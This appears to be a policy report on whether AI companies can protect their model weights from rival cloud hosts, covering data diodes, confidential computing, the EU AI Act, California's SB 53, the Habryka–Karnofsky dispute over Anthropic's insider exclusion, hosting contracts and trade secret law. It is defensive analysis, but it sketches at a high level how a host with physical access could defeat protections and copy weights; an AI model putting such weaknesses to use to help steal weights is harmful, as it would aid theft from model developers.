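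RAND's framework then uses data diodes, hardware links that carry data in only one direction. A simple diode might have a light source at one end of an optical cable and a detector at the other. Someone who took over the computer at the receiving end couldn't send anything back through that cable, even with full control of the software. A model still has to receive questions and return answers, so the system needs separate routes in and out. The outgoing route is the dangerous one, because a thief could try to disguise pieces of the weights as answers.

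Messages between the parts follow protocols that engineers have formally verified, as Amazon's engineers did with the Isolation Engine. Such proofs are practical only for small, simple systems, which is one reason RAND wants each component to have as few features as possible. The proofs also apply only to the design, so someone would still have to check that the builder followed it.

RAND recommends these facilities for national security, emergency response and trial projects. It acknowledges that their limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access make them unsuitable for general use.

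Those limits would be worse for training. Engineers often change the software during a training run to fix faults or try a better method, and the builders of a verified system would have to check every change. Training also needs a steady supply of data, and the company has to get the finished weights out, which this design is meant to prevent. Technicians need frequent access to a large cluster to replace failed hardware. A company could still use such a facility to serve a model it trained elsewhere.

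The design would help against a rival host only if someone other than the host built and ran the critical parts, because anyone who can enter the room can bypass a one-way link by installing a second cable.

### How "AI Security Priorities" ranked confidential computing

*AI Security Priorities*, in which Gekker and colleagues rank projects that would improve AI security, places confidential computing fourth in importance but gives it the lowest published score for cost-effectiveness. These results are compatible because the cost-effectiveness score measures how much one more project would contribute for the effort it took.

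The researchers drew about 60 ideas for projects from five interviews. At a workshop, 14 experts from industry, government and civil society added to the list and rated each project's importance from 1 to 5. The researchers converted these ratings to scores of -10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, so one top rating counted as much as ten of the next highest. Seven other experts estimated how much work each project would take, and the researchers counted the existing efforts they could find. To calculate a project's cost-effectiveness, they divided its average importance score by the product of its average work estimate and one plus the number of existing efforts.

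| Project | Importance | Cost-effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| National strategy to deter theft and sabotage of AI | 46.89 | 0.18 |
| Confidential computing | 42.73 | 0.02 |
| Tamper-proof hardware module for weights | 35.54 | 0.03 |
| Technical standards for AI security | 32.50 | 0.54 |
| Online collection of AI security resources | 8.75 | 2.29 |

The experts considered confidential computing about five times as important as a collection of resources, but the collection scored roughly 100 times higher for cost-effectiveness. A few people could build the collection quickly. A new confidential computing project scores low under the formula because the work on chips and software takes years and large companies are already doing it. These scores may help a small charity decide what to fund, but they have almost no bearing on whether an AI company should use confidential computing on a rival's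 machines.

The importance score is better evidence, although 14 people is a small group. The researchers also warn that recruiting through professional networks may have biased the sample. The experts disagreed less about confidential computing than about any of the other 19 projects with published scores.

Three of the researchers also have a commercial interest in the subject, because they work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI companies and helped design the ranking. Gekker and colleagues disclose this, and RAND arranged an independent review. The same few people have also written much of the work in this field. Sella Nevo and Dan Lahav helped write both RAND's 2024 report and the new agenda, and Lahav's company produced the confidential inference paper with Anthropic. Agreement among these publications is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among separate groups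 would be.

In the agenda, Gekker and colleagues also report that Microsoft and OpenAI are working to bring confidential computing to models served on Azure, and that Amazon and Anthropic are doing the same on Amazon's cloud. They don't say how far the work has progressed or whether it would prevent the host from accessing the weights. They add that most current projects cover serving, not training.

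They also list Amazon's Trainium as available hardware for trusted execution environments. This is hard to reconcile with public documentation from early 2026, which described no Trainium equivalent of Nvidia's protected mode. The list doesn't specify what protection Trainium offers, so a tenant would have to ask Amazon.

### What do laws and official guidance require?

Official texts make AI developers responsible for protecting their models' weights, but don't give the same responsibility to the companies that rent them computers.

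| Text | Tenant | Host |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's AI guidance | Not bound | Not bound |
| EU AI Act | Bound, if its model is among the most capable | Bound only for its own models |
| EU code of practice | Bound by its commitments if it signs | The same, for its own models |
| California's SB 53 | Bound, if it is large enough | Bound only for its own models |

NIST is writing AI supplements, called overlays, to its main catalog of security measures. The overlays are a starting point, and NIST states that organizations don't have to use them. NIST published the concept paper in August 2025 and took comments until February 2026 on an outline about fine-tuning predictive AI, the kind that sorts or forecasts. Fine-tuning such a system is very different from training a leading language model on a competitor's cluster. Guo and Tomlinson's guide to AI data centers is more relevant, but it is a draft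 and doesn't cover the building or its staff. A tenant could make NIST's guidance binding on a host by writing it into their contract.

General security standards leave a similar gap. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* compares several of them, including NIST's and ISO/IEC 27001, with the needs of data centers that train leading models. It covers only sites with one owner and one tenant, and warns that other ownership arrangements make the problem much more complicated.

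The EU's AI Act legally requires the maker of a general-purpose model that poses "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable models, to protect both the model and its physical infrastructure adequately. A maker that rents computers is therefore responsible for the security of buildings and machines that its host owns, and the Act leaves it to the maker to get the host's cooperation.

The EU's 2025 code of practice gives companies a voluntary way to show that they meet this duty. A company that signs the code's chapter on safety and security has to define which attackers its measures should stop, and these must include insiders. The chapter lists confidential computing among the measures for protecting unreleased weights, but only where appropriate. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon have signed the code, and xAI has signed this chapter. Most of the hosts have therefore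 accepted these commitments, but for their own models, so Google, for example, isn't required to protect Claude from Google itself.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers of leading models to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the developer secures unreleased weights against unauthorized transfer "by internal or external parties". Those words would cover a rival host whether or not it counted as an insider. But the law sets no minimum level of security, so a developer could comply without using confidential computing or mentioning its hosts.

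SB 53 also requires developers to report certain incidents to the state, but the theft of model weights counts only if it results in death or injury. A host that secretly copied a tenant's model to improve its own products would probably cause neither, so a tenant that discovered the copying would not have to report it under this provision.

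## Do AI companies promise protection against their own hosts?

In 2025 Anthropic promised strong protection against corporate spies, but its policy didn't make clear whether that included spies working for the companies that host its models. When a critic raised this in November, one Anthropic employee replied that the same security standard applied in the cloud. Another replied that the standard didn't cover theft ordered by a host's leaders. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, with fewer firm commitments.

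### What did Anthropic promise?

The Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) is Anthropic's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from AI. The early versions set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with safeguards that Anthropic had to adopt as its models became more dangerous. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI.

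Anthropic first applied the third level, ASL-3, to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), this level aims to make models harder to use for catastrophic harm and to protect their weights from theft. The policy's ASL-3 security standard called for Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights", and it listed which attackers this meant.

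| Attacker | Under the 2025 policy |
|---|---|
| Activist hackers, criminal hackers and terrorist groups | Covered |
| Corporate espionage teams | Covered |
| Insiders without access to systems that process weights | Covered |
| Insiders who have such access or can request it | Excluded |
| State programs that use broad, untargeted methods | Covered |
| State programs that specifically target Anthropic | Excluded |
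| About ten non-state groups with a state's resources or backing, able to develop new attacks from unknown flaws | Excluded |

Anthropic widened the exclusion for insiders on 14 May 2025, the same month it first used ASL-3. Until then it had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". In its version history, Anthropic (2026) describes the change as a minor revision to a footnote.

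### Habryka's argument

Oliver Habryka (2025), who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* that a company's weights can be no safer than the computers that hold them. Amazon and Google offered Claude in many of their cloud regions, and Microsoft had just announced that it would too, so he inferred that copies of the weights were in many ordinary data centers.

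He doubted that Anthropic had its own cameras in those buildings or access records that the host couldn't alter. A senior executive could therefore give an espionage team almost unlimited physical access to the machines, and a competent team could extract the weights without too much difficulty. Anthropic had promised protection against corporate espionage teams, so he concluded that it was probably breaking its policy.

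Habryka had no inside knowledge of how the hosts protected Claude. His main evidence was the confidential inference paper that Pattern Labs and Anthropic had published five months earlier. Most of the measures it recommended were not standard practice in data centers, and he took its framing and timing as signs that Anthropic's hosts didn't fully follow them. That was a reasonable guess. Gekker and colleagues later reported that Amazon and Anthropic were still working to bring confidential computing to models served on Amazon's cloud. TEE.fail, published a month before Habryka's post, had also shown that someone with physical access to a machine and control of its operating system could defeat even this kind of protection.

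Another commenter objected that walking up to a machine isn't the same as getting into it, and cited the restrictions Amazon's Nitro System places on staff. Habryka answered that people with unlimited access to hardware have a long record of breaking into it. Nitro protects well against a single technician, but much less well against an order from Amazon's leaders, who could have it changed.

In a postscript, Habryka guessed that the new deal with Microsoft had made matters worse, because he understood Microsoft's data centers to be less secure than Amazon's or Google's. If so, outside hackers might be able to steal the weights as well. He stressed that he wasn't confident of this, and he offered no evidence beyond Microsoft's reputation.

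Habryka had long thought Anthropic's security commitments were unrealistically ambitious, and he did not accuse the company of recklessness. He wasn't sure whether good security at Anthropic would be good for the world. One reader suggested that weak security could slow the race to build more powerful AI, because a company that expected rivals to steal its weights might hesitate to spend $100 billion on a training run. Habryka cared more about whether Anthropic kept to its policy. If it didn't, he wanted people to know, so that they could push for ways of governing AI that don't depend on companies' own promises.

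### How did Anthropic reply?

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied under the post that the company extended ASL-3 protections to every environment where it deployed its models, including the cloud. He wrote that Anthropic had made no exceptions for the hosts Habryka named and would have been in violation if it had. He said he couldn't discuss particular partnerships.

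This didn't settle the question, because a standard can apply to every data center and still not cover some attackers. Habryka asked whether Clinton was confident that no host could extract the weights, even with a senior executive's support. By Habryka's account, Clinton replied briefly in private that the May 2025 change, which excluded sophisticated insiders from the standard, addressed the concern.

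Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, made the same argument in public. He wrote that the May change put the threat Habryka described out of scope. He argued that people with authorized access to a system form a natural category, regardless of who employs them, because they are all hard to defend against. Companies also have their own reasons to limit the number of such people and to vet them.

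Karnofsky added that at the current level of AI capability he worried mainly about individual terrorists and small groups. He thought security that stopped most opportunistic thieves would be enough against them, and he didn't think a theft by Amazon or Google would add much to the risk. This makes sense for a policy about catastrophic harm, because Amazon is unlikely to use Claude to make a biological weapon. But Karnofsky accepted that theft by a host could matter more as models improved.

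### Who counts as an insider?

Anthropic's documents mostly support Habryka's view that insiders are people who work for Anthropic. The policy's list of attackers included "internal employees". Elsewhere, the policy required Anthropic to document how its models would meet the standard in a partner's environment, which suggests that Anthropic thought of hosts as outside companies with their own safeguards. In security plans published in October 2024, Anthropic wrote about educating employees on insider risk and limiting what they could access.

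Common usage partly supports Karnofsky's reading. He cited a definition from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency that he thought favored it. Another reader searched RAND's 2024 report and found the phrase "insider threats (e.g., company employees)". That phrase doesn't limit insiders to employees, but nearly all the report's other examples were employees too.

Habryka had also asked between 5 and 15 people, many with some security background, and found no one outside Anthropic who shared Karnofsky's reading. Claude and Google's Gemini also agreed with Habryka. This is weak evidence, because he chose whom to ask and the chatbots may have followed his framing. He estimated a 75 percent chance that a neutral third party would agree with him.

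The two men also disagreed about how many people the exclusion covered. Habryka estimated that Karnofsky's definition covered 2,000 to 3,000 people, while readers like himself had expected 50 to 100. He gave no calculation for either figure. Karnofsky replied that he didn't think thousands of people at Anthropic's partners had authorized access to the weights, and that most people who met the definition worked at Anthropic.

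Habryka pointed out that the policy referred more broadly to access to "systems that process model weights", without requiring permission to see the weights themselves. If access to the machines is enough, his estimate is plausible and could even be low, because Claude runs in many data centers, each with its own technicians. Karnofsky then said he had been thinking of people with authorized access to the weights, and that he didn't know why Anthropic had worded the policy differently.

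That clarification narrowed the exclusion but weakened his defense. Most executives and managers at a host are presumably not authorized to access Claude's weights. If only authorized people count as sophisticated insiders, the policy promises protection against everyone else, including an executive who orders a theft and the technicians who carry it out.

| Person | Habryka's reading | Karnofsky's clarified reading |
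|---|---|---|
| Anthropic engineer with access to the weights | Excluded | Excluded |
| Host employee authorized to access the weights | Covered | Excluded |
| Host technician with physical access only | Covered | Covered |
| Host executive without authorization | Covered | Apparently covered |

Karnofsky said his impression was that Anthropic was highly protected against partners' employees who could reach the machines but had no authorization. He added that this judgment wasn't his to make, and that he didn't know all the details of how Anthropic had checked its partners' security. Habryka thought the claim was unlikely, and the exchange ended there.

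Anthropic's exclusion of about ten powerful non-state groups gave it a better defense. Amazon, Google and Microsoft could fall under it because they have resources on the scale of a state's and employ researchers to find unknown flaws. Habryka rejected this defense because the theft would need neither a state's backing nor a new kind of attack. But the exclusion depended on a group's capabilities, not its method, and accepted state-scale resources as an alternative to state backing. His stronger objection was that if these companies qualified, it would be hard to keep the list to about ten, because other large technology companies have similar abilities.

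Habryka therefore has the stronger argument about what "insider" means. It is much less clear whether Anthropic broke its promise, because that also depends on the exclusion for powerful groups and on security arrangements that neither Anthropic nor its hosts have published.

Habryka proposed three ways to fix the policy. He preferred an explicit exception for major computing providers. Otherwise, Anthropic could stop using the word "insider" for this group, or at least define it. An explicit exception would be the most honest option if Anthropic can't stop its hosts, though it would be uncomfortable to publish. Karnofsky agreed to push for a clarification or revision.

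OpenAI and Google also rent computers, and the EU code of practice that both have signed requires them to plan for insider threats. Unless they specify whether a host's staff count as insiders, outsiders could have the same argument about them.

### Would a host try it?

Habryka guessed there was about a 50 percent chance that Google, Amazon or Microsoft had an espionage team capable of this kind of theft. He put the chance at about 6 percent that any of the three would think trying to steal a competitor's weights was worth the risk within the next year. He did not explain how he reached either number. Karnofsky doubted that these companies had teams for stealing from partners, or that executives would approve such a theft unless AI became far more capable.

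That year ended in November 2026 without any public evidence of an attempt. This is consistent with Habryka's 6 percent guess, but also with a much lower number or a theft that nobody noticed. His guesses also don't cover SpaceX, which began hosting Claude in 2026.

Max Hodak, a technology entrepreneur, dismissed the idea in an exchange with Habryka on X. Hodak argued that getting caught would hurt Microsoft far more than the theft could help it. He wrote that the theft would almost certainly be a serious crime and would permanently damage the company. He put the chance that Microsoft had a team attacking its own American customers at about zero.

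Habryka agreed that the theft looked like a bad bet at the time, but thought that could change within months. He asked Hodak to imagine that 30 percent of Microsoft's share price depended on having the best model, that stealing Claude would make Microsoft 10 percent more likely to have it, and that the chance of getting caught was below 10 percent.

If "10 percent more likely" means 10 percentage points, the expected gain is 10 percent of 30 percent, or 3 percent of Microsoft's value. With a 10 percent chance of getting caught, the expected loss is 10 percent of what exposure would cost. The theft would pay only if exposure cost Microsoft less than 30 percent of its value. Habryka argued that the share price wouldn't fall to zero and that the company might manage to blame someone else.

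The calculation leaves out the risk that the executives would go to prison, while most of the gain would go to shareholders. Habryka replied that executives under pressure do sometimes commit crimes, and cited Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests, from which he thought the company had much less to gain. The Volkswagen case shows that a large company can take part in a fraud with enormous consequences, but it is weak evidence of how often this happens.

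Hodak is probably right about ordinary conditions. A 10 percent chance of getting caught seems low for a theft that needs cooperation from executives, administrators and technicians. Amazon, Google and Microsoft own shares in Anthropic, so a theft that hurt its business could cost them money even if nobody discovered it. SpaceX would be risking a large part of its income.

These arguments concern a host's motives, but Anthropic had promised protection against a type of attacker. Habryka made this point to Hodak, arguing that a company that promises to resist corporate espionage teams can't simply leave out the teams most interested in its weights.

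### The policy since February 2026

Anthropic completely rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. The version that took effect on 8 July (Anthropic, 2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes that it can't commit to following the industry recommendations on its own. It reasons that if one developer paused to improve safety while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the pace.

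| What a model could do | Anthropic's own plan | Weight security recommended for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones | Apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses | Roughly RAND's SL4, depending on the likely attackers |
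| Automate or greatly speed up AI research | Ambitious security research; central logs of all critical AI development | Roughly SL4, against the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible safety regime |

Anthropic plans to keep its ASL-3 protections, and says that the details may change but the measures will be equally or more robust over time. This is a commitment about measures, whereas the 2025 standard was a commitment about results, because it named the attackers that Anthropic's security should stop. Critics could test that standard by asking, as Habryka did, whether a particular attacker could succeed. It is harder for outsiders to check that the measures are still as strong, since Anthropic keeps many of the details secret.

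For more dangerous models, Anthropic recommends SL4, the RAND security level that includes confidential computing. An AI company that reached it would have some technical protection against its hosts, but Anthropic doesn't commit to reaching it unilaterally. It has started what it calls "moonshot" research projects on security against the world's best-funded attackers. The projects are part of its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a set of public goals that it describes as "not hard commitments".

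In the one sentence of the recommendations that bears directly on rival hosts, Anthropic writes that developers bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime wouldn't need to treat each other as threats to their weights. If Google and Anthropic both had to follow the same strict safety rules, for example, Anthropic's security wouldn't have to be strong enough to stop Google. This is reasonable if the aim is to prevent a catastrophe, because Google would have to handle a stolen Claude as carefully as its own models, but the rules wouldn't protect Anthropic's commercial interests.

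Anthropic presents this regime as one that governments and independent bodies should create, so the sentence doesn't exempt Anthropic's hosts today. If anything, it implies that a rival developer could count as a threat to the most capable models until the regime exists. But the rival would count only if Anthropic considered an attack by it plausible, and Karnofsky did not.

The new policy also recommends that even malicious insiders with the highest level of access shouldn't be able to use a model to cause a catastrophe. Its suggested controls apply to employees and contractors, up to the company's chief executive, which is closer to Habryka's use of "insider" than to Karnofsky's. However, the passage is mainly about misuse inside an AI company and doesn't settle whether a host's staff are insiders. Anthropic's notes on the versions released between February and May 2026 don't list a new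 definition, but they are too brief to mention every change in a complete rewrite.

Anthropic now also publishes Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of its models and its measures against those dangers. It aims to have independent experts review these reports, but it may remove sensitive details from the public versions, including details about the organizations it works with. An outside reviewer might therefore learn how well Anthropic is protected from its hosts while the public does not.

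### What has Anthropic told investors?

In its October 2026 share prospectus, Anthropic called its relationship with Amazon, Google and Microsoft "multifaceted and complex". It warned that what these companies learn about its business and computing needs "could inform their competitive strategies", in a passage that Forlini quotes. The warning discloses this risk to investors but contains no promise to prevent it.

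Anthropic has built software that distributes its work among several kinds of chips and several cloud companies. The prospectus presents this as a way to lower costs and depend less on any one supplier. It is less good for security, because each additional host that serves a model needs its own copy of the weights.

Anthropic is leasing data centers through its Anthropic Direct program, which could reduce this exposure if the companies running them don't build competing models. But Forlini reports that outside partners will provide the buildings and power and manage the sites, so Anthropic would still have to trust another company's staff with physical access to its machines. That company would have less use for the weights than a rival would.

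Anthropic can't move away from its rivals quickly. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company has committed at least $475 billion to future cloud computing. At least $389.9 billion of that, or about 82 percent, would go to Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, SpaceX and Microsoft if the SpaceX deal runs its full term.

The prospectus also disclosed that Anthropic had delayed training a new model for more than a month to strengthen its defenses against weight theft, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that pretraining (the main training run) of the company's next model would be delayed by at least six weeks, from November to January. It isn't clear whether this is the same delay.

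Amodei wrote that delaying pretraining would give Anthropic time to improve "the security guarding its model weights" and the model's alignment (quoted in Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). He added that no particular incident had prompted the decision. A delay of this length is expensive for a company in a close race, so it is good evidence that Anthropic takes weight theft seriously. The published accounts don't specify which attackers the new measures are meant to stop, or whether they apply on rented computers.

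In the same essay, Amodei called for laws that would block training or deploying models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that he also wants independent evaluators to work inside AI companies with "employee-like access". Such an evaluator could examine the arrangements with hosts that Clinton said he couldn't discuss.

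## What protects the weights besides technology?

Contracts, trade secret law and the host's own business interests discourage a host from copying a tenant's weights, but they don't physically prevent it. They deter theft by leaving a host worse off if it gets caught, so a host that expected to escape detection would worry much less about them. A tenant therefore gains more from contract terms that would help it discover a theft than from terms that merely forbid one.

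### What can a hosting contract require?

A contract can set rules for the people and buildings that encryption doesn't cover. The usual rules work fairly well against a dishonest technician but much less well against the host itself.

| Term | What the host has to do | Weakness if the host is the thief |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Keep the tenant's data secret and use it only to provide the service | The tenant has to find out about a breach |
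| Separate room or cage | Keep the tenant's machines behind their own lock | The host controls the building and usually the guards |
| Access logs | Record everyone who enters the room or logs in to the machines | The host can alter a log it keeps itself |
| Audits | Let the tenant or an outside firm inspect the site and its records | The host can prepare for a visit |
| Erasure | Wipe or destroy drives when they fail or the lease ends | Nobody can prove that no other copy exists |

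A cage is a locked metal enclosure around one customer's machines in a shared hall. A tenant can strengthen these terms by installing its own cameras, inspecting without notice, and requiring the host to send it each log entry immediately. A team acting on an executive's orders might still get around these measures, but it would need more people to lie.

A tenant whose host is a competitor also needs a barrier between the host's AI researchers and the tenant's machines. The contract can bar those researchers from using the machines or seeing information about the machines, including power readings and maintenance records. This would be especially useful at Colossus 2, where SpaceX trains its own model.

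A contract's wording can leave gaps. *Replacement Through Knowledge Acquisition* (Dinneen and Vagle, 2026) examines the promises that AI companies make to business customers, who fear that the companies will learn from their data and then compete with them. Anthropic, for example, promises not to train models on customers' content, but that could still leave it free to use the content to build tests. Dinneen and Vagle recommend listing what the provider may do and forbidding everything else. AI companies could ask their own hosts for the same terms. A contract might let the host use power readings only for billing and repairs.

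Erasure is easiest when the tenant has encrypted its drives and the host has never had the key, because the tenant can then destroy the key instead of trusting the host to wipe the drives. On an unprotected machine, the host could have read the key from memory, so the tenant has to rely on the host's promise to erase the weights. That promise may matter soon, because SpaceX has told its regulator that it could use Anthropic's capacity for its own models if Anthropic left.

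The right to end the contract also needs careful drafting. Anthropic can end its contracts with the three big cloud companies only over a serious breach that the supplier doesn't fix. A supplier caught with copied weights might argue that it had fixed the breach by deleting them, so a customer would want the right to end the contract immediately after a theft.

### Which of these terms are public?

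Very few security terms are public for the deals between AI companies and rival hosts. The clearest is in Google's contract with SpaceX, which lets Google keep ownership of its models and related data. That would help Google in court, but it doesn't specify who may enter the server room or read a machine's memory. No terms on locked cages, access logs, audits or data erasure appear to be public for any of these deals.

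Amazon's standard service terms include its claim that staff have no technical means of reading customers' content on Nitro machines, so the claim is a contractual promise to ordinary customers. Anthropic presumably negotiated its own contract, which could offer stronger or weaker protection.

Anthropic published 33 exhibits with its October prospectus. The list in Rijo (2026), *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, includes two office leases, a chip lease, and financing agreements with Amazon, Broadcom and Google, but no contract for hosting Claude on a competitor's computers. Anthropic also blacked out large parts of the commercial agreements, including prices and capacity. Securities rules allow this for confidential details that aren't material to investors.

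SpaceX left its agreements with Anthropic out of its filings. According to Cape Fear Advisors, SpaceX based its case for omitting them on the 90-day exit. Some deals are hard to trace. In *Adding it Up*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) compared Anthropic's amended prospectus with its partners' filings and found 18 relationships, only four of which both sides named.

After SpaceX announced the Anthropic deal in May, Musk wrote on social media that SpaceX "reserves the right to reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*, reports that the press release did not mention this right and the contract may not include it. If the contract does, SpaceX could reclaim the computers suddenly and leave Anthropic little time to erase its data.

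Companies have good reason to keep the details of guards and cameras secret. But they could disclose that they have a right to audit their hosts, because that would be useful to investors and would barely help a thief.

### What counts as theft under US law?

The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets the owner of a trade secret sue someone who knowingly acquires it by improper means, or who uses or discloses it without permission in breach of a duty of secrecy. Improper means include theft, electronic spying and breaching such a duty, but not working out the secret independently. A host that copied weights in breach of its contract would easily fit this definition, but one that estimated the length of a training run from its own electricity meter probably wouldn't, unless the contract forbade it.

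Trade secret law protects information only if the owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and it is valuable because others don't have it. Weights easily meet the second condition. The first exists because an owner who leaves information unguarded has hardly treated it as a secret. Dinneen and Vagle warn that sharing a secret without an express duty of confidentiality can destroy its legal status, so the confidentiality clause also supports any later lawsuit.

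Reasonable measures don't have to be perfect. But if GPUs with confidential computing become normal for this kind of work, a host accused of theft could argue that a tenant who left it off had been careless. Turning it on may therefore help a tenant in court even if a determined host could break it.

The owner must also identify the secret precisely. Dinneen and Vagle expect many business customers to fail this requirement, because their valuable knowledge is spread across millions of words of prompts and files. An AI company can identify its weights more easily, because it can point to one file. It would have more trouble identifying its training methods, which aren't all in one place.

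A court can order a thief to stop using a secret and delete it. It can also award the owner's losses plus any gains by the thief not already counted in those losses, or a reasonable royalty instead. If the theft was willful and malicious, the court can add up to twice that amount. If a court put the damages for a stolen model at $2 billion, the host could therefore owe up to $6 billion. That is about two months of the rent that SpaceX expects from Anthropic at full capacity, so SpaceX could easily lose more money if Anthropic left as a tenant.

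Trade secret theft is also a federal crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison for an individual. A company can be fined up to $5 million or three times the secret's value to it, whichever is greater. That value includes the development costs the company avoided, which for a leading model would include the training run.

Other laws fit less well. Hacking laws punish unauthorized access to a computer, but here the thief owns the computer. US copyright protects works by human authors, and it isn't clear that numbers set by training software qualify.

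### Could a tenant prove that a rival used its weights?

A tenant would find it hard to prove this without records or a witness from inside the host. Dinneen and Vagle similarly argue that business customers can't reliably detect misuse of their data, because only the AI company knows what it trained on. The evidence against a host would depend on what the host did with the copy.

| Use of the stolen weights | Evidence it might leave |
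|---|---|
| Running the model privately | Files, logs and witnesses inside the company |
| Training the model further and releasing the result | Weights that still resemble the original |
| Using the model's answers to train a new one | Similar answers, which could have other causes |

If the host trained the stolen model further, a court could order it to hand over the new model's weights for comparison. Ordinary fine-tuning changes most weights only slightly, so a close match would be very strong evidence of copying.

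A new model trained on the stolen model's answers would have entirely different weights. It might sound like Claude, but a model can also pick up Claude's habits from text on the web or from answers bought through an ordinary account. Buying answers to train a rival model may break Anthropic's terms, but it isn't theft of the weights. The tenant would need other evidence, such as a suspicious access log or an employee willing to talk, to connect the new model to a theft.

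This case is also harder to remedy. A judge could order the host to delete a direct copy. Dinneen and Vagle think a judge would be unlikely to order a company to delete a whole model for having absorbed a trade secret, since the penalty would be disproportionate. They think the judge might make the company pay royalties instead. In that case, the host would keep a model it had improved by theft, and the tenant would get money, probably years later.

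### What if the host has a right to the weights?

Microsoft has a license to OpenAI's models, so it can lawfully use technology that another host would have to steal. Under terms the companies announced in October 2025, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products last through 2032. These rights cover the weights, the architecture, and the code for running and fine-tuning the models, but not OpenAI's consumer hardware.

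Microsoft also has rights to OpenAI's research, which includes confidential development methods and models intended only for internal use. These rights last through 2030 or until an expert panel confirms that OpenAI has built artificial general intelligence (AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work), whichever comes first.

Microsoft has since given up its exclusive access to OpenAI's models and products under a revised partnership, according to Malik (2026) in *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset*. Losing exclusivity doesn't by itself end Microsoft's access, so the 2032 date presumably still applies. Sweezy (2026), in *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models*, reports that the new agreement also leaves Microsoft free to compete directly with OpenAI.

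OpenAI therefore has little reason to hide a licensed model from Microsoft as a company. Encrypting the model on Azure still protects the weights from individual Microsoft employees, intruders and other customers. But if Microsoft keeps its own copy under the license, the weights are only as safe as that copy, however well OpenAI protects the machines it rents.

The license also changes what would count as theft. Microsoft would break the law by using the weights in ways the license forbids, or by keeping them after its rights end. OpenAI would need the contract to specify who may use the weights, for what purpose, and how Microsoft must erase its copies. Once the research rights end, Microsoft might have no right to see an unreleased OpenAI model on Azure, and OpenAI would then need the same protection from Microsoft that Anthropic needs from its hosts.

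Anthropic has not announced a similar license for any of its hosts.

### Would stealing be worth it for the host?

The rent is probably worth more to most hosts than a stolen model. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue*, reports that Anthropic has overtaken the US government as SpaceX's largest customer and that SpaceX's AI unit has made its first quarterly profit. Microsoft also depends heavily on OpenAI, which brought it $10 billion in the quarter to September, about 11 percent of Microsoft's revenue and more than it earned from Xbox, according to Bishop (2026) in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*.

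Much of this rent can be profit, because the host has already paid for the machines. Antoine Chkaiban, an analyst at New Street Research, told Roytburg in May that the original SpaceX deal would bring in $3 billion to $4 billion a year, including more than $2.5 billion in cash profit. The deal has since grown several times larger.

A host caught stealing could also lose its other cloud customers. SpaceX has fewer cloud customers than Amazon, Google or Microsoft, but one of them is Google, which could hardly ignore a theft from Anthropic. Google also has a financial reason to want Anthropic to do well, because it backs a $35 billion loan that Anthropic took out to lease chips, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in Dina (2026), *Anthropic is getting a fleet of data centres*.

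However, the value of having the best model gives a host a reason to copy the weights. In May, Chkaiban estimated that Grok earned less than $1 billion a year, while Anthropic was on track for more than $40 billion. Musk said in July that no company had released a model as good as Anthropic's (quoted in Zimmermann, 2026, *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner*). A host whose own model is far behind would gain the most from a copy, mainly by using it to speed up its own research. If AI systems became good enough to give their owner a lasting lead in research, that gain could exceed any rental income.

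The threat of losing rent also deters a host less as a lease nears its end, because a host that expects the tenant to leave has little future rent to lose but still has access to the weights until the last day. SpaceX's short notice period makes this a realistic concern. Three months before the deal, Musk had called Anthropic "evil". Gene Munster of Deepwater Asset Management gave the deal an 80 percent chance of lasting two years, and his main concern was that Musk might change his mind. A tenant that expected a hostile ending could move its newest models elsewhere before giving notice.

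### What thefts are known?

No host appears to have been publicly accused of copying a tenant's weights. This is only mildly reassuring, because a tenant might never notice such a theft.

The closest precedent is an EU investigation in which Amazon was accused of using private business data from sellers in its online store to make its own retail decisions and compete with them. Dinneen and Vagle explain that Amazon voluntarily committed to stop using the data, and that the EU later wrote the commitment into its Digital Markets Act. The alleged misuse of sales data is very different from stealing an AI model, but the case shows why customers worry when a supplier is also a competitor. US antitrust law would probably help a tenant less, since it protects competition in general rather than individual competitors.

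Individual employees have stolen AI secrets. In the best-documented case, trial evidence showed that Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential AI material to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). While still at Google, he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese startup and later founded another. He downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned.

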